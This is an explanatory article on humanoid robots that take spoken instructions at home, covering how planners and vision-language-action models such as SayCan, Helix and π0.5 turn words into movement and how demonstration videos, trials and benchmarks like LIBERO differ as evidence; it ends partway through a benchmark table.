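# Humanoid robots that take spoken instructions at home: how they work, and how far demonstration videos are from reliable use

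## Humanoid robots for the home and the evidence about them

A humanoid robot has a head, two arms and a roughly human build, and usually walks on two legs. Since 2025, several companies have shown these robots in kitchens and living rooms taking spoken requests, doing the chores and sometimes giving a reason for what they did. Buyers can already pay deposits on some models. The public cannot easily tell how often one of these robots would finish a chore in an ordinary home without human help, because most of the available footage is video that the makers chose to release.

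The draft robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), defines a humanoid as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". Moving here includes both travelling on the lower limbs and handling things with the upper ones. Companies use the term more loosely. Robot.com, which used to make delivery robots, sells a "wheeled humanoid" for packing orders and loading boxes, as Popa reported in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (2026). Having wheels instead of legs matters a great deal on stairs, though it makes little difference to tasks such as folding a towel.

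### Terms

A humanoid robot can be teleoperated or autonomous. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, often at a distance and wearing a virtual-reality headset. For example, a worker in another city moves their own arms, and the robot in the kitchen repeats the movements to put the plates in the dishwasher. An autonomous robot does this using its own software. The owner says "load the dishwasher" and leaves the room, and no person steers the robot during the task. The current edition of the vocabulary, ISO (2021), requires a robot to have some autonomy and gives a teleoperated arm as an example of a "robotic device" rather than a robot. By that standard, a humanoid that only ever moved under remote control would arguably not be a robot.

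There is a large grey area between the two, where a robot works autonomously but a person sometimes intervenes. An intervention is any moment when a person takes over, helps, resets or stops the robot while it is working autonomously. If a robot loads nine plates, jams the tenth against the rack, and a remote operator steers the arm free, that counts as an intervention, even if it lasts three seconds and the robot does the rest alone.

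A policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A towel-folding policy, for example, takes in the camera image and the robot's joint positions, outputs the next small hand movement, then repeats with a new image. A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text that can describe a scene and answer questions about it. Given a photograph of a breakfast table and the question "which cup is empty?", it answers only in words. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements, so "bring me the empty cup" makes the robot's arm move. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as a VLA only if it generates the control commands directly, which excludes systems that pick a skill such as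 "grasp cup" from a ready-made list.

A trial is one attempt at a task from a set starting state, scored by a rule that the testers fixed beforehand. For example, ten towels lie in a basket by the sofa, someone says "fold the towels", and the attempt succeeds only if all ten are in a neat stack after fifteen minutes. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task, so 13 successes in 20 trials is 65%. The score also depends on the rule. A robot that always folded eight of the ten towels would score 0% here, but 80% if the testers gave partial credit.

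### Why a home is harder than a factory

Factories around the world install about half a million industrial robots a year, mostly big arms that lift, weld and paint. The journalist James Vincent gave that figure in Science Friday's *What’s The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025) and estimated that American companies had perhaps a dozen humanoids at work. He expected humanoids to take hold in warehouses first, if anywhere, because the work there is largely moving goods.

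Even there the robots need a good deal of preparation. In May 2026 a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot from the Chinese firm Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and drop them down a chute. Each box took about 40 seconds, though Galbot said its newer installations were twice as fast. The company had to retrain the robot for each new product, which it said took five minutes. That is manageable in a warehouse, but households regularly bring home unfamiliar objects and have no staff to retrain the robot.

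Every home has different objects in different places, as the model developer Physical Intelligence said when presenting *π0.5* (2025). The company called the biggest challenge in robotics generalisation, which means keeping up performance in places, or with objects or wordings, that were not in the training data. Even a single living room changes constantly, with things lying about unpredictably, as the robot maker Figure remarked in eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Picks Up Toys, Wipes Surfaces in New Demo*.

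A change in lighting could once spoil a robot demonstration, but Pete Florence, who heads the robotics company Generalist, told Understanding AI that a new background is now basically a "solved" problem for his company. He gave packing a backpack as an example of what remains hard. It is unclear whether a current robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a bag with a zip could do the same with a bag that has buckles.

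Household objects also change shape. The position of a closed cardboard box can be described with six numbers, three for where it is and three for how it is turned. A crumpled towel has no such short description, so Figure dropped explicit models of the object when it trained its robots to fold laundry. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes such models as "brittle and unreliable" for cloth. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that a pillow, a bag of chips and a glass of water behave very differently when someone picks them up. A robot that does backflips may be no use in a kitchen, because in acrobatics it has to predict how its own body and the floor will behave, and "the floor doesn't do anything", as the robotics executive Brian Machado told the newsletter.

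Finally, a home robot has to be safe around the people who live there. Agility Robotics keeps its warehouse humanoids in enclosures away from workers. A home has no such enclosure, its residents have no training, and a toddler or a cat can be underfoot. Most legged humanoids fall over if their motors stop. 1X, a Norwegian-American company that wants to put legged humanoids into homes, has built its robot to be light and to give way on contact, but it still excluded families with young children from the test programme it planned for late 2026. Privacy is also a concern, because the robot carries cameras through the bedrooms and a stranger may be watching through them.

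### From single-task machines to household humanoids

For decades, a robot did one job, using movements a programmer had written out. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) names Honda's Asimo, unveiled in October 2000, as an early humanoid, but these early robots had no way to turn an open-ended request into a suitable action.

Language models supplied part of that from 2022. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen robot asked, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model on its own may suggest a vacuum cleaner even if the kitchen has none or the robot cannot use one. The researchers at Google therefore used the language model as a planner, the part of the system that breaks a request into steps. The model rated how useful each of the robot's trained skills would be as the next step, and the system multiplied that rating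 by an estimate of the skill's chance of working in the present situation. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product, and the system repeated the calculation for the next step. In tests on 101 tasks in a real kitchen, adding the estimate of success nearly doubled performance. The robot could still use only the skills on its list.

A year later, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed the list in *RT-2*. They trained vision-language models to output arm movements in the same format as words, and introduced the name vision-language-action model for the result. (Kawaharazuka and colleagues also apply the name to some earlier systems.) In about 6,000 trials, the robot followed commands that were not in its robot training data, and it could pick out a rock as a makeshift hammer. Knowledge from the web widened the range of requests the robot could act on, but its physical skills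 stayed within what the robot data covered. That data came from 13 robots working for 17 months in an office kitchen.

In 2025 developers turned to the home. Figure presented a VLA for humanoids, Figure's *Helix*, in February, and in April Physical Intelligence presented a model meant for homes it had not been trained in. A shortage of training data limited progress. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced an agreement with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 residential units, to help Figure gather more. 1X planned to collect data by putting robots in homes, at first under human control, and to use the recordings to train software that could take over. Vincent, who described this plan, thought it an open question whether it would work. The robotics industry's federation was also cautious, writing in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* in August 2025 that mass adoption of humanoids as universal household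 helpers "may not happen in the near or medium term".

### The makers in late 2026

Four manufacturers often come up in discussions of home humanoids. Figure, in California, and 1X aim directly at the home. Mielnik reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) that 1X expected its robot NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, with operators partly controlling it at first. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of robotics news, Tesla has begun making the first production-quality units of its Optimus, though its chief executive, Elon Musk, concedes that the AI is not finished. Unitree, in China, is best known for robots that dance and do martial arts. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence matter mainly for their models. Google DeepMind built RT-2, and Physical Intelligence supplies the software for other companies' robots, including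 Robot.com's.

Very few of the humanoids now leaving factories go to households, so shipment figures don't show how well these robots do chores. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to 杨's *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (2026). The Chinese company AgiBot shipped the most, about 9,700, followed by Unitree with just over 7,000. More than 60% of the machines were for entertainment, research, education and data collection, about 19% for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. That leaves at most about 3% for everything else, including housework. Chinese makers accounted for over 97% of shipments in the same period, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), so Figure, 1X, Tesla and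 all other makers outside China together accounted for less than 3%. Shipments for the year passed 38,000 in the third quarter, with most of the growth coming from parks, shops and other public venues, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence that a robot has completed a task doesn't show that it can do the task quickly or reliably. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 handling tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later Physical Intelligence announced that its robot had done ten of them. The claim was true, but Understanding AI notes that the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly every task.

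A demonstration video shows that a robot did something at least once. It doesn't show how many takes failed, and a person may have been steering the robot. According to *Media Monitor*, a 2026 promotional film from Unitree, in which a humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped victim, never shows whether the robot had an operator.

Counted trials on real robots measure how often the robot succeeds under stated conditions. Salvador reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes that had supplied no training data, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Even the weaker model would have produced a faultless video about once in eleven attempts. Trial results can also mislead, because the tester chooses the tasks and the rule for what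 counts as success, and a short run can make a robot look more reliable than it is. A robot that fails a quarter of the time will still complete ten trials without a failure in about 6% of cases.

Laboratory experiments can show what causes a robot's actions. To test whether a robot uses the words of an instruction, a researcher can change "red cup" to "blue cup" and leave the table as it is. If the arm goes to the same cup, the words made no difference. Similar experiments can test whether a robot's explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reason reflects what actually caused the action. These set-ups are deliberately artificial, and success in them is weak evidence that a robot will work in a cluttered kitchen. Simulation, in which a computer model stands in for both robot and home, allows thousands of attempts from identical starting points, so it suits comparisons between policies.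 It is weakest at modelling physical contact, especially with the cloth and liquids that make homes difficult for robots.

Safety needs a different kind of evidence, because a serious accident may be too rare to show up in a few hundred trials. Engineers work out what would happen if a motor stopped or a hand closed too hard, and testers deliberately give the robot dangerous instructions or try to break into its software. This work can show that a harm is possible and how it could happen, but it seldom shows how often it would happen.

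Only observation in homes shows how well the robots work for users. It can measure reliability, which is how often a robot completes a task without failure or intervention over many ordinary uses. Even a robot with a 95% success rate will fail about once a week if it does three chores a day. Observers also have to record who was in control, because a person may be operating the robot remotely. Understanding AI expected some of the first home deployments to rely heavily on this kind of teleoperation.

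## How a spoken instruction becomes movement

Suppose someone tells a robot, "put the dirty cups in the dishwasher". The robot's software has to turn the sound into words, find the cups in the camera image, decide what to do first, produce the movements and check whether they worked. To produce the movements, it has to send every joint a new target many times a second. Older systems had a separate program for each of these steps. Newer ones use one or two neural networks for most of them, which has made the robots more versatile and their failures harder to trace.

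### From the microphone to the cups

Speech recognition is usually separate from the robot's main model. Figure trained Helix on camera images and text commands, and π0.5, the household model from Physical Intelligence, also takes its instructions as text, so another program has to transcribe the speech first. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and gesture, so it doesn't show which object a person means by "not that one" while pointing. Transcription errors are easy to overlook because the rest of the system may work perfectly on the wrong words, for example by searching for caps when the person asked for cups.

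Next the software has to connect the words to things in the room. Vision-language models recognise cups easily, but the only sign that a cup is dirty may be a coffee ring that can't be seen except from above. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 to mark the relevant objects before choosing a step. The model outputs the corners of a box around the mitten or the drawer as four coordinates, in the same format as words, so an engineer can check the box against the picture. Helix has no such intermediate output, and any information about the cup's position stays inside the network as numbers that nobody can read directly.

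Camera placement also matters. The robots that Physical Intelligence used for π0.5 have one camera facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. Figure has put cameras in the palms of its latest robot because a closing hand hides the cup from the head camera just when the robot needs to see it. None of these cameras can see a cup behind the kettle until the robot or the kettle moves. A robot that misses that cup loads the cups it has found and stops as if it had finished, without signalling an error.

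### Choosing from a list of skills

The kitchen robot that Ahn and colleagues built at Google in 2022 ran a system known as SayCan, which shows the step-choosing stage in its plainest form. It scores each skill on its fixed list as

score = p(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × p(the skill succeeds, given the present state)

and the highest score wins. For the first factor, the researchers did not let the language model write a plan freely, but had it calculate how probable each skill's name would be as the next line of one. The second factor comes from a value function, a separate network that had learned from earlier attempts to estimate, from the current camera image, the chance that a skill will work if the robot starts it now.

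When the robot gets the request about the cups, it is standing in the doorway and the cups are on a table three metres away. All the numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Relevance | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Go to the table | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Open the dishwasher | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
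| Go to the sofa | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 |

Picking up a cup is the most relevant skill, but the cups are out of reach, so the robot goes to the table. The system then adds "go to the table" to the plan and scores the whole list again. With the cups now in front of the robot, picking one up might have a relevance of 0.60 and a chance of success of 0.80, which gives it the highest score, 0.48. The cycle repeats until "done" has the highest score.

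The same table shows how the rule can go wrong. If a chair blocks the way, the chance of reaching the table may drop from 0.90 to 0.02, which lowers its product to 0.005. "Pick up a cup" now leads with 0.025, so the robot tries to grasp a cup even though the nearest one is three metres away. The rule ranks the skills against each other but has no minimum score below which the robot should stop and ask for help, though a designer could easily add one. It also chooses one step at a time. Google's robot had a single arm, so picking up a cup before opening the dishwasher would have left it without a free hand for the door.

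A less obvious weakness is that SayCan's language model, which supplied the first factor, received text but no camera image. It could not identify which cups were dirty, and the word "dirty" would not have affected what the robot did unless the list included a skill specifically for dirty cups. But SayCan was easier to inspect than any of the later designs, because an engineer investigating a failure could read the scores and see whether the language model, the value function or the skill itself had caused it.

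### A slow model and a fast one

A vision-language-action model needs no list, but a large network takes time to run. When Figure introduced Helix in February 2025, it said that vision-language models are general but slow, while the policies that control movement are fast but narrow. Helix therefore runs one of each at the same time.

The slow part of Helix is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), already trained on images and text from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the command in words. It uses these to produce a latent vector, a list of numbers that sums up what the robot should be doing, in a code the network developed during training. The fast part has only 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It takes the latest vector, a newer camera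 image and newer joint readings, and outputs 35 numbers that set targets for the wrists, individual fingers, torso and head.

The fast policy therefore makes between 22 and 29 small movements for each vector it receives. It can adjust the hand within a few thousandths of a second if somebody nudges the cup. A spoken correction such as "no, the other cup" has no effect until the speech program has finished its transcript and the slow model has completed another cycle, which takes at least a ninth of a second. That delay is short enough for handling crockery. The more serious limitation is that only the vector passes between the two networks. If it points to the wrong cup, the fast policy will grasp that cup, and the system contains no text that would reveal the mistake.

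Figure trained both networks together on about 500 hours of teleoperated movement. Training used the error in the predicted movement to adjust the fast network and, through the vector, the slow one, so the vector came to encode information that helped reproduce the operators' movements. Figure also delayed the slow network's input during training to match its lag on the real robot. Otherwise, the fast network would have learned to rely on more recent information than it would get in use.

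The recordings came without instructions, so Figure used another vision-language model to infer a likely command for each clip. This takes little effort and yields thousands of pairs of words and movements. The drawback for home use is that every instruction fits what the operator then did, so this method gives the robot no practice in recognising a request that makes no sense in the room, such as one for cups when there are none.

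Helix moved only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a version that also controls the legs and adds a third network for balance. This balance layer runs 1,000 times a second and has only ten million parameters. The middle network now takes in images from the head and palm cameras, the joint positions, and readings from fingertip touch sensors that can register a weight of three grams. It sets a target for every joint in the body 200 times a second, and the balance layer turns those targets into motor commands that keep the robot upright. The vision-language model can handle longer commands, including "Walk to the dishwasher and open it", and still passes vectors rather than words to the middle network.

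Figure trained the balance layer to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, entirely in simulation, with more than 200,000 environments running in parallel. The company reports that this layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Earlier humanoids typically walked, stopped, steadied themselves and then reached out, because separate programs controlled the legs and the arms. Helix 02 can walk and reach at the same time, and in Figure's kitchen video the robot shuts a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot while its hands are full. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company did not give an error rate or say how many attempts the video took.

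The balance layer receives joint readings and the motion of the robot's body, but no images, so it can respond to a slippery tile only after the foot has begun to slide. The two networks above it must steer the robot around hazards such as the tile or a cat. If they fail, the balance layer still works to keep the robot standing on whatever it has stepped on.

### Writing the next step in words

π0.5 puts a sentence where Helix has a vector. Given the camera images and the request, the model first writes a subtask, for example "pick up the cup", and then generates the movement for that subtask. When Physical Intelligence told the robot in one unfamiliar home to place the dishes in the sink, the model produced a series of such phrases, among them "pick up the spoon" and "put cup in the sink". SayCan and many later systems used two separate models for planning and movement, whereas here one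 network does both. The machines themselves were not humanoids. They have two arms with simple grippers on a wheeled base with a lift.

In plain notation, the model splits the problem like this:

p(subtask and movement | images, request) = p(subtask | images, request) × p(movement | images, subtask)

The request does not appear in the last term, so once the model has written the subtask, the owner's words no longer affect the movement. Suppose there are two cups on the counter and the owner asks for the dirty one. If the model writes "pick up the cup", the part that generates the movement has no information about which cup the owner meant. The word "dirty" has an effect only if the subtask includes it, and most of the subtasks that Physical Intelligence prints as examples are three to five words long. An engineer can at least detect this kind of error by reading the subtask and seeing that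 the adjective is missing.

The model learned to write subtasks from two kinds of data. People labelled each stretch of the robot recordings with what the robot was doing. Expert users also steered a trained robot by voice alone, one command at a time, and their commands became examples of good planning. Recordings of mobile robots doing housework, about 400 hours from about 100 homes, made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web.

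Physical Intelligence records two scores in some of its tests to find out which half of the system caused a failure. One is how often the robot reaches for the object named in the command, and the other is how often that object ends up in the right place.

### How flow matching produces a movement

The movements come from the action expert, a smaller network attached to the main one, with 300 million parameters. It outputs a chunk, a short sequence of future movements for the whole robot, rather than one position at a time. Physical Intelligence trained it with a method called flow matching.

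If half of the human operators pick up a cup by the handle, on its left, and the other half by the rim, on its right, a network trained to minimize average squared error will aim the hand between the two, where there is nothing to hold. (Figure trained the first Helix with this simpler kind of loss, which works best when the demonstrations resemble each other.) Flow matching avoids this averaging by starting from random numbers and turning them, step by step, into one of the movements a person might have made.

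In training, the computer takes a recorded movement *a* and a list of random numbers *ω* (omega) of the same length. It picks a proportion *τ* (tau) between 0 and 1 and mixes them:

x = τ · a + (1 − τ) · ω

With τ at 0 the mixture is pure noise, and with τ at 1 it is the recorded movement. The network *f* receives the mixture *x*, the observation *o* (camera images and joint positions) and the words *ℓ*. It has to predict the difference between the noise and the movement, and the loss measures how far off it is:

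loss = ‖(ω − a) − f(x, o, ℓ)‖²

The double bars with the small 2 mean that the computer squares the error in each number and adds up the results. Training lowers the average of this loss over many recordings, random lists and values of τ.

The difference ω − a points from the movement back towards the noise, so the robot subtracts it to get from noise to movement. It starts from fresh random numbers and takes ten steps, each time subtracting a tenth of the network's prediction of this difference and feeding the result back in. Suppose the movement is a single number, four centimetres to the right, and the random starting value is −1. The correct prediction is −1 − 4 = −5. Subtracting a tenth of that adds 0.5 each time, so ten steps lead from −1 to 4. With the cup, the first steps may head for a blend of the movements towards the handle and the rim. But once the numbers get closer to one of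 those movements, the predictions shift towards it too, and the hand ends up at either the handle or the rim.

The complete training loss for π0.5 has a second part, because the same model must also write:

total loss = error in the text + α · ‖(ω − a) − f(x, o, ℓ)‖²

For the first 280,000 training steps, Physical Intelligence set α to 0 and represented movements as symbols, like words in a text. This makes training much faster, but generating a movement symbol by symbol is too slow for a robot that has to react. The company therefore added the action expert and set α to 10 for the last 80,000 steps.

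The robot receives new targets 50 times a second for 18 or 19 quantities, including the arm joints, grippers and base speed. Simple controllers then pull each joint towards its target, like a spring with a damper. According to Physical Intelligence, the system has no separate trajectory planning and no collision detection. If the network generates a path through the open dishwasher door, no later stage of the software will detect the problem.

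### What words leave out

A subtask such as "open the fridge door" gives the goal but not the way to hold the handle. Ai, Amin and colleagues give this example in *π0.7*, which describes Physical Intelligence's successor to π0.5. They add that some things, like the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, are hard to put into words at all. Their model therefore accepts pictures as well as text. A second network, derived from an image generator, takes the current camera view and the subtask and draws what the scene should look like a moment later, for instance with the gripper closed around the handle. The policy then generates a movement towards the pictured state. The pictures give the system more detail, but it can also fail in a new way, since the image generator can draw a grasp that the robot cannot perform.

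π0.7 has about five billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert, and it learned from poor attempts as well as good ones. Ordinarily that would be a bad idea, because a policy copies the mistakes in its data along with everything else. The researchers got round this by labelling each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a mark wherever the robot had made a mistake. At home the system can then ask for a fast movement of quality 5 with no mistakes, and the failures in the training data have still taught the network what a bad attempt looks like.

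The two companies disagree about how closely to link language and movement in training. In Helix, movement errors also adjust the vision-language model. Ai and colleagues prevent this in π0.7, so its vision-language part learns only from text-like targets, which they consider more stable.

People can also teach π0.7 by talking. Ai and colleagues describe how someone talked the robot through putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, one step at a time. The researchers could then use the record of that coaching to fine-tune the part that writes the subtasks, after which the robot did the task without a coach. Coaching works only for new combinations of movements that the robot can already make, so it can't teach the robot to turn a dial if the policy has never learned that movement.

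In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload their own recordings to fine-tune a model on the company's computers, then run it there over a network connection. Helix, by contrast, runs on processors inside the robot. When the model runs in a data centre, a poor home internet connection can also interrupt a task such as loading a dishwasher.

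### Google DeepMind's planner and policy

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, uses separate models for planning and movement, as SayCan did, but has no fixed list of skills. The planner is a vision-language model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (for "embodied reasoning"), which can also search the web. If asked to load the cups, it could in principle look up whether a hand-painted mug belongs in a dishwasher. It sends each step in words to a VLA, which writes out some reasoning before it moves the robot, though that reasoning may not reflect what actually causes the movement.

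Both halves now have newer versions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), published on 30 July, presented a planner that is better at understanding video, using software tools and coordinating several robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published the same day, announced a VLA that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) noted that its dexterity still lagged behind. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) claimed improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety for the next version.

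A planner that sends the policy free text, rather than choosing from a list, can give instructions that no engineer foresaw. However, there is no guarantee that the robot has learned to carry them out. Every entry on SayCan's list corresponded to a skill that the robot had practised, and the value function estimated whether that skill would work at that moment. A planner that writes its own instructions can produce "wedge the cup between the plates", which is sensible but may be far beyond anything the policy has learned to do.

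### Learning from people instead of from text

From RT-2 to Helix 02, developers took a network already trained on images and language and taught it to control a robot's movements. Figure changed this approach with Helix 2.5 in September 2026. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) explains that the company began pretraining with random weights, meaning the network had no earlier training, and used only Index, Figure's own collection of recordings of human behaviour. Figure then fine-tuned the model separately for tidying toys, folding towels and making a bed.

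Figure collects the recordings through a phone app. According to its *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy such data, but no vendor could supply enough of it with the variety and quality it wanted. By September the app was collecting about 35 minutes of human activity every second, Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技 reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. That is equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the recordings. Figure had already tried the idea on a smaller scale in Project Go-Big, where its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms purely from video filmed from a person's point of view.

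Other companies are taking the same approach. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had pretrained its model DYNA-2 on more than a million hours of such video, roughly 170 years of waking life. People do housework all day without being paid to operate a robot, so video of them is far more plentiful than recordings of teleoperated robots. The video shows how a person steps round a bed or gathers up a towel, but not which motor currents would make a robot do the same.

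To measure what Index contributed, Figure trained a second set of policies on the same data for the three chores, with the same network design and settings, but without the pretraining. These were the policies that did much worse in the 30 unfamiliar homes, so the gap is good evidence that the human recordings helped. The comparison does not show whether they help more than a vision-language model would, because Figure did not test an otherwise identical policy that started from one. Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy and reported similar success with half the task data. But Helix 02 had learned from data collected in the place where the company tested it, so the two differed in more than their starting point.

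Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of data from Index, with the largest portion eight times the size of the smallest. Each time the data doubled, the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell, and it fell so regularly that Figure could forecast the result for the largest portion almost exactly from the smaller ones. 腾讯科技 cautions that the experiment varied only the amount of data, not the size of the model. The forecast was also of prediction error, not of whether the robot finishes its chores, and a policy that matches human movements more closely on average can still let go of a cup at the wrong moment.

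Language played very little part in Figure's test. Each chore had its own saved version of the network, so choosing a version already determined what the robot would do, and a button marked "bed" would have worked as well as a spoken request. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, described the robots as working in the rented homes "without any new training". That is true of the homes, but each chore had needed its own training. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology magazine 极客公园, says explicitly that the robot did not hear a sentence and work out from it how to make a bed.

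The first Helix could follow a command that did not name the object, which this arrangement makes difficult. Told to "pick up the desert item", it picked up a toy cactus. Its vision-language model had learned the connection between cactuses and deserts from the text and images it was trained on. Recordings of people tidying their living rooms contain plenty of information about grasping but almost none about deserts, unless someone adds descriptions in words.

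A language model could decide which of the three chores a request calls for. This would be SayCan's arrangement with "make the bed" on the list instead of "pick up a cup", and the robot could still do only what was on the list. It would handle "tidy up in here" quite well. "Fold the towels, but leave the blue one" is harder, because the exception has to reach the policy while it is folding, and a policy that has only learned to fold every towel cannot act on it. Loading a dishwasher could become a fourth chore, but telling the dirty cups from the clean ones would still require a network that can connect the word "dirty" to what the camera shows. Figure may well combine the two approaches in a later model.

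### Noticing that a step has failed

A robot also has to detect when a task is finished. Figure gave Helix an extra output alongside its 35 movement targets, an estimate of the percentage of the task completed. When the estimate gets close to 100, the system can start the next command. Helix learns to make this estimate, like the movements, from demonstrations that mostly went well. If a cup slips out of the hand without the cameras recording it, the arm may finish its usual motion over the rack and the estimate may still rise to 100.

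Touch helps a robot correct mistakes as it moves. *Scaling Helix*, Figure's account of robots sorting parcels, describes adding the forces on the robot's hands and a short history of its actions to the policy's input. The robot could then adjust in mid-movement if a parcel shifted or a grasp went slightly wrong. Helix 2.5 makes larger corrections. According to 腾讯科技, it may step back and change its stance after a poor grasp, or walk round to the far side of the bed.

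A robot needs memory to avoid some mistakes. Once the dishwasher door is shut, no camera image can show whether three cups went in or four. A robot whose model chooses each step from the current view alone may look for a cup it has already loaded, or leave behind one that it put down on the way. π0.7 compresses earlier video frames into a fixed amount of information that it keeps alongside the current frames, so storing newer details can leave less room for older ones.

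Correcting a slip is also easier than understanding why something keeps failing. 极客公园 describes conventional VLAs as learning which movements go with which images. In a situation outside its training, such a model may repeat the movement that has just failed. If a cup won't fit in the rack, a robot with no comparable example in its data may keep pushing, whereas a person would turn the cup over or move a plate.

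Recovery matters because errors add up over a long chore. The dishwasher video for Helix 02 contains 61 actions. If each had an independent 99% chance of success and the robot never recovered from a failure, it would finish the sequence only about 54% of the time. If it noticed half of its failures and retried each of those once, again with a 99% chance of success, it would finish about 73% of the time. To finish 95% of the time without recovery, it would need to succeed at each action more than 99.9% of the time.

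## Experiments on whether robots follow the instruction they are given

A robot can fail a request because it misunderstood the instruction or because it moved badly. If the owner asks for the red cup and the arm goes straight to the blue one, the instruction did not direct the arm correctly. If the arm goes to the red cup but knocks it over, the movement was at fault. Both count as failures in a plain success rate, although they need different fixes.

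Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, therefore recorded two numbers, much as Physical Intelligence does in some of its tests. "Grounding" is the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, and "success" is the share in which the robot completes the task. In one set of simulated tests, they gave models a new instruction in a familiar scene. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, touched the named object in 70.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 34.4%, which means that much of its difficulty was with movement. OpenVLA-OFT, another widely used VLA, touched the named object in only 6.8%. Touching is an imperfect sign of understanding, though, because π0 also touched the object from its training task in 37.1% of attempts, so it must have touched both objects in at least 8%.

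Some changes of wording are better tests than others of whether a robot uses the words. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch the red cup in a particular kitchen, and a tester changes only the instruction.

| New instruction | Robot that uses the words | Robot that goes by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring the blue cup" | Goes to the blue cup | Goes to the red cup |
| "Fetch me the crimson mug" | Goes to the red cup | Goes to the red cup |
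| None | Stays still | Goes to the red cup |
| "Bring the teapot" (there is none) | Stays still or asks | Goes to the red cup |

Researchers cannot distinguish the two robots by rewording the instruction, because both go to the red cup. This has caused much confusion about published scores.

### LIBERO and its two revisions

Most of these experiments build on LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark in which a simulated arm moves bowls, bottles and tins. It has four suites of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025 many models scored above 95%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions shift by amounts too small to see. When they varied the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, scores that had been above 90% fell to as low as 0.0%.

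Researchers told a model to put the salad dressing in a basket, and it made nearly the same movement when they replaced the instruction with "xxx". When they put a tin of alphabet soup in place of the dressing, the model grasped the soup, and when they took the dressing away, it grasped empty air. Another model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

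Some of the fall to zero is unrelated to language. When the researchers moved an object well away from its usual place, the arm often went to the old position. The robot may have identified the right object but have only a memorised movement for reaching it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one thing at a time. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of them.

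| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

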